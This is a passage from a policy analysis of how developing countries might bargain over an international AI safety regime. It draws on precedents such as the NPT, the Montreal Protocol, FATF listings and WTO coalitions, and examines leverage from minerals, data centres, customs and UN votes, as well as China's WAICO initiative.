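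India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory and because its rival China had tested a bomb in 1964. In May 1974 India tested its own device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. They published common export guidelines in 1978 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines called for restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because such plants can make both reactor fuel and material for bombs. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites.

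Many developing countries saw the guidelines as a breach of Article IV. India had never joined the treaty, yet the suppliers had restricted sales to countries that had joined and complied with it. Those countries had no seat at the London meetings. In 1980 the IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to work out terms for dependable access, but it met until 1987 without reaching agreement.

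The suppliers then weakened the bargain by giving similar access to a country that had not joined the treaty. In 2008, after a long American campaign, they exempted India, which had built the bomb outside the treaty, from the 1992 rule, so it could buy reactors and fuel much as members could. The suppliers could reply that India had a good record of not passing on its technology and had put more of its reactors under inspection. But countries like Brazil, which had given up the option of a bomb, received no comparable favour.

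### Did nuclear help reward restraint?

The bargain was meant to direct peaceful nuclear help to states that gave up weapons and to keep those states from changing their minds. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tested the second aim using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Allowing for factors such as wealth and conflict with other states, it found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, especially when they also faced a security threat. Even help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or building research reactors, raised the risk. In a companion study, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favoured their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. Politics therefore seems to have played a large part in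 who got help.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, asked the same question about the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help and one that Fuhrmann's agreements do not cover. Using its project records, they found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel.

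In both studies, the ambition to build a bomb may explain the aid, because a government that already wants one has good reason to request training and reactors. Statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it. At most a few dozen countries have ever explored building weapons, so a few cases can change the estimates. Hymans (2011) draws on a case study of Tito's Yugoslavia to argue that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes the weak link between energy programmes and proliferation largely to policies that governments adopted because they feared proliferation. An energy programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to spot, and a state that depends on foreign fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

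On the second view, access serves as leverage rather than a reward, because once a country relies on foreign reactor fuel, the supplier can threaten to cut it off. The same could be true of a country that builds its public services on foreign AI models, which would give suppliers a reason not to offer downloadable weights.

None of this research directly tests whether Article IV persuaded states to join. A common explanation is that they joined for security. Most members had no prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up almost nothing and gained some assurance about their neighbours. The United States protected several of the states that could have built one and pressed them to sign. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue that Washington and Moscow colluded to impose the treaty on their allies and others.

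Argentina and Brazil had nuclear industries and ambitions, and could have had the benefits of Article IV from the start, but they stayed out of the treaty for decades, calling it discriminatory. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after civilian governments had ended the two countries' rivalry and set up mutual inspections. The suppliers' 1992 rule had also made it harder for countries outside the regime to buy equipment. Security and the fear of losing supplies both fit this timing better than Article IV does.

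Access still mattered to some governments. West Germany and Japan delayed ratifying the NPT until the mid-1970s, partly to make sure that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. But they wanted to protect industries they already had, not to obtain technology they lacked. A country with neither a weapons option nor a nuclear industry gave up almost nothing by joining, and Article IV was a modest additional benefit.

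### Joining without benefits

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that penalties can bring countries into a regime without any promise of access. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later added the financing of terrorism. Its 40 Recommendations require countries to criminalise these activities, supervise banks, identify the real owners of companies and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not a treaty, and no court enforces them. The FATF has 40 members, two of them regional organisations, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies and without a vote on the rules.

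In 2000 and 2001 the FATF reviewed 47 jurisdictions and put 23 on a public list of "non-cooperative" ones, including Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt and several Caribbean islands. All 23 changed their laws and had come off the list by October 2006. The FATF now keeps two lists. A country on the "grey list" has agreed to a plan to fix its weaknesses and faces closer monitoring. The "black list" is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, against which the FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures.

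Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank that handles payments from a listed country risks fines at home, so it asks more questions, charges more or closes the account. This makes the threat more credible than the trade sanctions Barrett doubted, because no government has to give up its own exports to carry it out.

An International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimates that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country went on the grey list. The paper covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and uses a machine-learning method to choose which of many other economic factors to control for. Listing often coincides with other trouble, such as political instability, so some of the fall may have other causes.

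Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect in a study for the Center for Global Development, which used monthly records of payments between countries on SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before, and they found little evidence of an effect on trade. The two studies measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Taken together, the penalty looks real, but its size is uncertain.

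Governments behave as though the penalty is large. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted ones. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and worked through a 34-point plan before leaving it in 2022. South Africa and Nigeria, both listed in 2023, changed their laws and left in 2025.

Compliance is much better in law than in practice. In a 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76 per cent of assessed countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Yet 97 per cent had low or moderate ratings for how well their banks and other businesses prevented laundering. A poor country can copy a model law in months, but it needs trained investigators and supervisors to enforce it. International organisations offer some technical help, but the standards do not guarantee any.

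The penalties also caused resentment, because poorer countries spent a lot of time on the grey list while laundered money often ended up in rich ones. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on wealthier countries and larger financial sectors, and gave the least developed countries more time to prepare. So even a regime that could enforce its rules without offering benefits eventually had to make its treatment of poor countries look fairer.

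### Comparing the cases

None of these regimes isolates the effect of guaranteed access, because the Montreal Protocol added money shortly before its export ban took effect and most NPT members had nothing to give up. Even so, an access guarantee had its clearest effect on India and China, which could supply themselves and could have undermined the ozone regime. Penalties worked on countries that depended on foreign banks, markets or supplies, though the FATF's record suggests that penalties get countries to sign up more easily than they get them to build working institutions. Most of the other countries that joined these regimes had little to lose by doing so.

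The table also includes the WTO's intellectual property rules and the Pandemic Agreement.

| Regime | Cost of joining | Access promised | Promise kept? | Penalty for staying out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 terms | Low for small users, high for India and China | General help with substitutes, no fund | Replaced in 1990 | Trade bans from 1990 | 23 low-use developing countries in by mid-1990; India and China out |
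| Montreal Protocol, 1990 terms | As above, with stricter limits | All agreed extra costs of complying | Money mostly, technology less so; 2027–29 budget well below need | Wider bans, including exports from 1993 | China joined in 1991, India in 1992; now universal |
| NPT | Almost nothing for most, high for states able to build a bomb | Exchange of peaceful technology, no amounts | Partly; suppliers added conditions | None in the treaty; tighter supplier rules from 1992 | Nearly universal; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined |
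| FATF standards | Moderate: laws, supervisors, reporting | None | Not applicable | Grey and black lists | More than 200 jurisdictions committed; weak in practice |
| TRIPS, 1994 | High for countries with generic drug industries | Wider trade access; incentives for technology transfer to the poorest | Textile quotas ended; little technology moved | Loss of guaranteed access to the largest markets | Binds every WTO member |
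| Pandemic Agreement | Sharing pathogens quickly | Target of 20% of participating manufacturers' production | Not yet in force | None | Not open for signature |

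## What Global South states can offer or withhold on AI

In the pandemic talks, developing countries had pathogen samples that others wanted. They have no single equivalent for AI. Some have minerals, some have data centres or busy ports, and all have a vote at the UN. The leverage each asset gives depends on who needs it, how easily they could get it elsewhere, and whether its holder has ever withheld it.

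### Minerals

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must help write the rules for AI and tied this to the continent's mineral wealth (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Neither threatened to withhold anything, and both governments were mainly asking for factories. Suminwa wanted Congo to process its own cobalt and proposed a UN framework that would share the value more fairly (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). On the day Lamola spoke, South Africa's trade minister was in New York seeking American finance, technology and long-term purchase contracts for mining projects (SAnews, *Tau calls for SA-US partnership to drive critical minerals beneficiation*, 2026).

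Congo mined 73 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026), and it has repeatedly restricted exports. It banned cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October. In June 2026 it banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates to force companies to process them in Congo, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026). On 30 November 2026 it suspended all cobalt exports again. The regulator blamed falling prices, according to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026), and did not mention AI.

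Even as a way to raise prices, withholding cobalt has worked only temporarily. The average cobalt price rose by about a quarter in 2025. Congo's cobalt exports in the first half of 2026 were 59 per cent below their 2024 level, yet by September near-term bargaining power was shifting back to buyers, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026).

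Cobalt is also a poor way to put pressure on AI developers. It is used mainly in batteries, and many battery makers are switching to cobalt-free cells. The United States consumes about 8,000 tonnes a year, less than 4 per cent of what Congo mines, and Indonesia alone mines more than five times what the United States consumes. China refines and uses more cobalt than any other country, so an embargo would hurt Chinese battery makers long before it affected an American AI company.

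China itself dominates the supply of several minerals that chips depend on. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts its share of refined gallium and rare earths above 90 per cent. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* quotes IEA projections that data centres' needs in 2030 will equal 11 per cent of 2024 demand for gallium but only 2 per cent for copper, Congo's other big export. South Africa has slightly more leverage, since hard disks contain platinum and ruthenium and it mines most of the world's supply of both. But disk makers need only small amounts and could stockpile them.

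A government can still demand something unrelated in exchange for a mineral. Half the cobalt used in the United States goes into superalloys, mainly for jet engines, and Washington wants Congo's minerals to depend less on China. Congo could ask for AI access in return. But a partnership signed in December 2025 already gives American investors the first chance to bid for certain projects, and Congo has more urgent requests, such as help against the rebellion in its east.

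### Sites, power and capital

The Gulf states can offer AI developers the land, electricity and money they need for data centres. The United Arab Emirates had 476 megawatts of data-centre capacity operating in 2026, the most in the Gulf, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi company G42 plans a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, inside a five-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than six gigawatts, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

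Industry estimates from 2025 put operating data centre capacity at a little over one gigawatt in India, somewhat less in Brazil, and more than half a gigawatt in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. These totals include ordinary cloud and banking servers, so the capacity suited to training frontier models is much smaller.

Developers can build elsewhere if a host asks for too much, and the Gulf has become riskier. The Emirates began revising the plan for the five-gigawatt campus after Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Hosts also depend on foreign companies for advanced chips, and a campus can train very little without those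 chips.

The United Arab Emirates has accepted restrictions in exchange for access to American technology. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In late 2025 the American government approved sales of advanced chips to G42, subject to security and reporting rules. This is probably the closest example so far of a Global South country accepting limits in return for frontier technology. But the deal was with one government and one company, and other countries got nothing from it.

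### Customs enforcement

A regime that controls chips has to track where they go after the first sale. Smugglers move restricted chips to China through third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. Countries with large ports or many data centres can make smuggling harder. Malaysia, for example, has required permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips since July 2025.

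A government can easily withhold customs help by inspecting fewer containers without announcing it. That makes the help awkward to bargain with openly, but it gives chip exporters a reason to keep the government content. Exporters can instead sell the country fewer chips or insist on chips that report their location. Malaysia introduced its permits while Washington was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia, so fear of losing supplies probably influenced it more than any offer did.

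### Users, markets and data

A government can bar a company from selling its AI model unless the company meets local rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions found are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these governments legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

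The rules may also do little to change the models. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures it files in each market. If so, only a rule that required changes to the model would do more, and countries with large markets have a better chance of enforcing one.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. European and American authorities were also pressing the company at the time, so the blocks were only part of the reason for that promise. Blocking a chatbot may get one fault fixed, but it also deprives local users of the service, and a company would probably leave a small market rather than agree to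 supply it with compute or cheap models for years.

Data gives these states even less leverage. Developers want more text and speech in African and Asian languages, but much of what exists is already on the open web, just as pathogen sequences are in open databases. Governments could withhold health or tax records, but developers can do without them.

### Votes and legitimacy at the UN

The Group of 77 has more than 130 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel went ahead, but the vote did not oblige the United States to follow the panel's recommendations. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* that South Africa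 wanted the Assembly to go further and commit to developing a global framework.

These votes matter most to those who want a regime to include more than rich countries and China. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can convene talks, draft standards and make them legitimate. Guterres's proposed framework depends on such support. Legitimacy matters less to a regime that can punish outsiders, as the FATF does.

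### The Chinese alternative

A state's leverage also depends on what it can get without joining a safety regime. Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models that anyone can download. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models' scores on a benchmark index from the firm Artificial Analysis. It finds that the best open-weight model it lists, China's GLM-5.2, reached the score of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 about 3.4 months later.

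Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Even a ten-month gap may not matter much for translating leaflets or tutoring pupils, but a three-month gap might matter for defending a government's computers against attackers who use the newest models.

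The invented AI-using state described earlier would lose 40 units from a binding limit and gain 5 from standing and 100 from access. Suppose a free Chinese model would give it 80 of those 100 units. Access through the regime then adds only 20, so joining brings at most 25. That is less than the 40 it would lose, so the state stays out even if it fully trusts the promise of access. It would join only if the free model were worth less than 65 units. A Western-led regime that offered cheap models would therefore offer these countries something they mostly have already.

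Open-weight models are free to download, but the largest need expensive processors to run, and a country without those processors has to rent them. A regime could therefore still offer compute as a benefit, and the free models would make that offer more valuable.

The alternative weakens if China joins the same regime and the rules stop companies from publishing powerful models. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall behind as closed models improved. If closed models kept improving at the same pace, a model three months behind would be 15 months behind a year later. If the regime also froze training, the gap would stop growing, and the old copies would keep most of their value. The alternative would remain intact if China joined a regime that required only testing and incident reports and let its companies keep publishing.

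If China joined, outsiders could also lose their alternative supplier of chips and cloud services, giving the regime the kind of leverage that Washington and Brussels used to impose TRIPS. Even if China stayed out, its companies might stop releasing open models for commercial reasons, and Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest models closed. A government that plans to stay outside is therefore relying on Chinese government and company decisions that it cannot influence.

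### Which regimes need these states

| Regime | Whose cooperation it needs | What other Global South states add |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Whoever wants to sign; a majority if the UN adopts it | Votes and legitimacy |
| Shared testing and incident reporting | Countries with frontier developers, for access to the models | Reports of local incidents, tests in local languages |
| Limits on training or capability | The United States, China and any country that could host a large training run | Almost nothing at first |
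| Chip control | Chip-making countries, data-centre hosts and transit ports | Import records |
| Control of model weights | Countries with developers, plus hosts that store the weights | Little, since they cannot recall published copies |

A testing regime can start with a few producers, and each additional country makes its incident reports more complete. Leaving out Barbados would do little harm. Gaps matter much more for chip controls, because smugglers can route chips through a single careless port. Members of a chip control regime therefore have the strongest reason to reward cooperation, but mostly from a small group of countries that includes Malaysia and the Emirates. Belfield's focus on five to ten companies suits the early stages of a regime, while Scher and colleagues' demand for worldwide coverage makes more sense for a halt that has to last.

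The countries with the least technology thus have the least bargaining power under the strictest regimes. If DR Congo refused to sign a training cap, its refusal would not make anyone less safe for years. Its cobalt would give it leverage only if it tied exports to the AI negotiations and accepted the lost revenue. So far, it has accepted such losses only to support prices and local industry.

### If Washington and Beijing agree

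A deal between the United States and China might seem to make guaranteed benefits unnecessary. In the more careful proposals for a slowdown, as Amir describes them, the few actors able to build the most capable systems would verify each other's compliance. If those two countries agreed, they could cut off chips to any state that refused, leaving it without a comparable supplier. Most governments would then join, or comply without joining, whether or not they were promised access to benefits. The NPT is a precedent, if Coe and Vaynman are right that Washington and Moscow colluded to impose it.

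The objection is right about countries that only use AI. Their signatures would add little to such a deal, and they would lose much of their bargaining power. Countries that host data centres would keep some, because they already have chips that last for years, so a threat to stop future sales would take time to affect them. Inspectors also cannot enter a campus in Abu Dhabi or Johor without the host's consent. A host might still accept inspections, but it could ask for something in return.

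More countries would also matter as the deal aged, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. A training run that needs a huge campus today may later fit into a modest data centre. The two governments in a bilateral deal would eventually have to win over other countries or keep threatening a growing number of them. No such deal exists, and while the two governments compete, each has a reason to offer terms that keep other countries from choosing its rival. The Emirates' chips show that a well-placed country can profit from this.

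## How developing-country coalitions form and split

A small state like Barbados cannot delay an AI safety regime alone, but a hundred governments acting together could at least delay a UN text. Developing countries have bargained in groups at trade talks for decades. Some of those groups won more than expected, and others split in the last days of a conference.

### Demanding and trading

A coalition can make a common demand and block agreement until the other side meets it. Negotiation researchers call this a distributive strategy, because the coalition is trying to claim a larger share of what is at stake. It can also use an integrative strategy, conceding things it values less in return for things it values more. Many coalitions mix the two, starting with hard demands and offering concessions later.

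A coalition's threat to block matters most where decisions need consensus, as at the WTO. Odell (2010), in *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, argues that other governments are more likely to believe the threat if the members want similar things, so that outsiders cannot easily divide them, and if the group includes powerful states that might block even if their allies gave up. Size also helps, provided the group stays together.

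The coalition also needs a tolerable fallback, because the worst deal a government will accept depends on what it expects to have if there is no deal. Odell considers these expectations a better guide to results than a state's power or size. They can also be too optimistic. In experiments, people who argue one side of a dispute rate their alternatives to a deal more highly than people who get the same information but are told to think as neutrals. A government that counts on free Chinese models could overestimate that fallback and hold out too long.

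### Two coalitions at Doha

The coalition behind the 2001 Doha declaration on medicines made significant gains, although it had no obvious power and large drug companies and their home governments opposed it. In *Reframing the issue*, Odell and Sell (2006) set out to explain why.

The way the coalition described the dispute over TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, probably helped its case. Patent owners had presented TRIPS as protection against theft. African governments and health campaigners asked instead whether a treaty should stop a government from treating people with HIV. In October 2001, after letters containing anthrax killed several Americans, the US government threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. That made it harder for Washington to object when poorer countries wanted to do the same.

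The coalition also had a good fallback, since its members would have kept their existing TRIPS rights if there had been no declaration. The United States and the EU had more to lose, because they wanted the Doha meeting to launch a new round of trade talks, which needed every WTO member's consent.

The United States made separate offers to some developing countries, including a temporary freeze on patent disputes with sub-Saharan African countries and a longer transition period for the least developed. More than 80 countries led by the Africa Group still stayed together, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health*. They also compromised on the declaration, which reaffirmed members' commitment to TRIPS. Activists complained that rich countries had kept out the legally binding language most members wanted.

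India belonged to this coalition and also to the Like Minded Group, which did much worse at the same conference. The group had 14 members by then, including Pakistan, Malaysia and Kenya. It wanted rich countries to correct imbalances left by the Uruguay Round and would not agree to any gains for them until they did. *The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition* (Narlikar and Odell, 2006) finds that the group ended up with small gains and one major loss, though it helped to delay another.

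The two coalitions differed in agenda as well as strategy. The medicines coalition had one issue that voters in rich countries could understand, while the Like Minded Group had a long list of technical complaints. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of strategy and agenda. But a long list also makes compromise harder, because every item matters to at least one member and no member wants to be the one to give something up.

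### How blocs come apart

A coalition that only makes demands gives its opponents a reason to split it, because a few separate deals require smaller concessions than meeting the demands in full. *Bargaining Together in Cancun* (Narlikar and Tussie, 2003) describes how, once one member seems about to leave, the others tend to fear ending up alone and start to leave too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten AI-using states demand an access contract worth 100 units to each of them, and the regime's members offer each a vague promise worth 30. The ten think that holding out has a 50 per cent chance of winning the contract, and that they can still accept the promise if it fails, so holding out is worth 65 to each on average. The members privately offer one state 70, and it signs. The others now put their chances at 40 per cent, which lowers the value of holding out to 58, so an offer of 60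 is enough to win over a second state. If that second departure ends the bloc, the other eight settle for 30 each. The ten states then receive 370 units in total instead of the 1,000 they demanded.

A richer member of the bloc could prevent the second departure. If India gave each smaller member something worth 15 for staying, such as time on its processors, holding out would be worth 73 and the offer of 60 would fail. Drawing on Narlikar's research, Ismail, a former South African trade negotiator, includes such side-payments and a visible willingness to negotiate among the things that keep a coalition together.

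The G22, a group of developing countries at the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún, survived pressure to split. It formed after the United States and the EU produced a joint text on agriculture that left most of their own farm subsidies in place. Observers expected the group to collapse because Brazil and Argentina wanted to export more food, while India wanted to protect hundreds of millions of people who lived off small farms. The members first settled this difference among themselves, with a formula that required deep cuts from rich countries and much less from poor ones.

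Washington reportedly offered some Central American members better access for their exports and threatened to slow regional trade deals. The Observer reported at the time that the EU was also pressing members to leave. The group stayed together, and Narlikar and Tussie think this was mainly because Brazil, China and India showed no sign of breaking ranks. If one of the three had wavered, the smaller members could not have risked staying.

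The G22 still gained nothing from the conference, which collapsed over a separate dispute about whether to negotiate rules on investment, competition, government procurement and customs procedures. Delegates never had to make a final decision on agriculture, so nobody knows whether the group would have held together if they had. Narlikar and Tussie argue that it should have used its unity to trade concessions at the end. Delegates told them this is hard because developing countries struggle to agree on one common position, let alone a fallback. In the pandemic talks, the Africa Group and the Group for Equity have also kept to a common demand, but they have not yet faced a final offer.

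Other developing countries can also go ahead without a bloc that refuses to negotiate. In the mid-1980s ten countries, including Brazil and India, opposed bringing services such as banking into the GATT. They drafted their own text and refused to discuss it with anyone else. Twenty other developing countries worked with nine smaller rich ones instead. Diplomats called this group Café au Lait because Colombia and Switzerland led it, and its draft became the basis for the Uruguay Round. The same could happen with AI if a few developing countries and some smaller rich ones wrote the first serious text on testing. A Group of 77 that had waited for guaranteed benefits would then have to negotiate over a text that others had written.

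### What the blocs have agreed on AI

The Group of 77 was founded in 1964 and makes decisions by consensus. Its chair changes every year and speaks for all its members at the UN. At a 2023 summit on science and technology in Havana, its leaders rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. On AI, the group has since asked for finance, skills, technology and a part in writing the rules. Any member can support this list, but the group has not said which items it would give up to get the others.

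China turned much of this list into a General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. Member states encouraged one another to help developing countries through training, joint research and shared knowledge, but set no amounts of aid or deadlines. They also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Chinese diplomats also use against export controls.

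Three months earlier the Assembly had adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, also without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors. Governments evidently saw no need to choose between a text stressing safety and one stressing access. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN to follow up on capacity-building. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text from the leaders of that organization, a security group that includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan. In it, the leaders mention the Group of Friends and agree to cooperate on AI applications "on a voluntary basis".

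BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and South Africa soon joined. The South Centre now lists 11 members, including Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance that put the UN at the centre and called for wider access to the technology, respect for each country's digital sovereignty, and fair payment for the use of protected content. But the group includes a country that develops frontier models, another that hosts American data centres, and governments under American sanctions, so it would struggle to agree on chips or inspections.

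The African Union's 55 members have gone further in working out what they want. Their Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is mainly a development plan, covering skills, data, computing power, investment and risk reduction. In April 2025 most African governments backed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, 20 times the size of the fund that Guterres later asked for. The $60 billion is a target to be raised from public, private and charitable sources, and no donor has promised to supply it.

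Governments did not make their cooperation on safety conditional on access in any of these texts. They could include both without giving anything up because the safety provisions required so little. In the pathogen talks, developing countries set an explicit condition only when rich countries asked for a specific duty to share samples and sequences. The blocs may well do the same on AI once someone asks them for a specific commitment.

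### The organisation in Shanghai

China offers developing countries a body of their own to join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia among them. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, adds Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Belarus, and reports 10 African and 12 Asian signatories.

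The annual AI conference that opened in Shanghai the next day drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties*, 2026), so most of the governments that came had not signed. Eight more signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

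According to the ministry's summary, the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary contains nothing else on safety, such as tests, capability limits, incident reports or inspections. As described, the organisation would give states concerned about safety a forum to discuss it, without imposing restrictions that might worry other states.

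Most of the promised benefits come from Beijing rather than the organisation. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South*, a 2026 commentary on the state news site China.org.cn, is best read as the founders' account. It lists 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres for members of regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. It also credits open-source Chinese models with lowering costs. The places average 1,000 a year, or about eight per member of the Group of 77.

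None of these benefits seems to depend on signing the Shanghai agreement. An African country can use the African Union's centre without joining WAICO, and anyone can download the models. In the rule for joining, A is therefore close to zero. C is too, so the main reasons to sign are standing and Beijing's goodwill. That explains why many governments joined quickly, and it suggests that their membership is weak evidence of what they would accept in a stricter regime.

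The organisation has delivered almost nothing so far. China became the first member to ratify the agreement only in November 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. It may become a useful channel for training and equipment, or it may remain a secretariat with many nominal participants. A few ratifications in 2027 would not be enough to show which.

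### Where interests diverge

| Countries | What they most want | Who could offer it to them separately |
|---|---|---|
| India | Its own models, and a leading role in setting rules | The United States, through chips and investment |
| Gulf states | Advanced chips for data centres | The United States; China if its chips improve |
| Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa | Local industry, rules that protect their markets | The United States, China and the EU |
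| Least developed countries | Money, trained people, electricity | Donors, development banks, China |

In 2024 India's cabinet approved a national AI programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The programme subsidises processors for Indian companies and supports several that train their own models. A promise of cheap access to an American or Chinese model could undercut those companies. India also competes with China to speak for the Global South. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary plan for wider access to basic AI resources. According to the South Centre, 92 countries had signed the summit's main declaration by March. India does not seem to have signed the Shanghai agreement.

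The Gulf states want American chips, which a wider coalition cannot give them, and the Emirates got better terms alone than they could have expected as one of 130 countries bargaining together. In the summer of 2026, the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the Emirates after they supported it in the conflict with Iran, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Separate offers like this break up blocs, though the United States did not make this one with AI coalitions in mind.

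A data centre full of advanced chips would be of little use to the least developed countries without electricity and engineers. They want grants and training, but they would have to compete for any fund with middle-income countries that are much better at writing proposals. Many African governments saw a similar conflict of interest around the 2003 WTO meeting in Cancún. They suspected that the G22 cared mainly about selling to rich markets, while they worried about protecting fragile businesses at home.

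Some leaders are also wary of safety rules themselves. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, as telling the Shanghai conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". Others fear depending on any foreign supplier. At a forum in Cairo that autumn, the former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf warned that AI could deepen the Global South's reliance on foreign software, data and computing power, according to *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. He proposed more cooperation among developing countries, including joint training and applications in local languages. Chinese models would reduce dependence on American companies, but countries using them would still rely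 on foreign technology.

These differences matter less for some demands than for others. In 2001, one country could use the right to override a patent without limiting another's use of it. The same is true of the right to download a model or read safety test results, so a bloc could probably stay united in demanding such rights. Processors and grants have to be divided, because Dhaka cannot use an hour of computing time that goes to Nairobi. A coalition that demanded a fixed amount of compute would have to agree on how to share it, and each member would have a reason to strike its own deal first.

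### Pick a side, join everything or block

Most developing countries will probably join every agreement that requires little of them. Kazakhstan has signed both the Shanghai agreement and the European-led Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The two are compatible because neither puts binding restrictions on its signatories. Joining both gives a government two sets of contacts, avoids offending Beijing or the Europeans, and keeps two possible suppliers interested.

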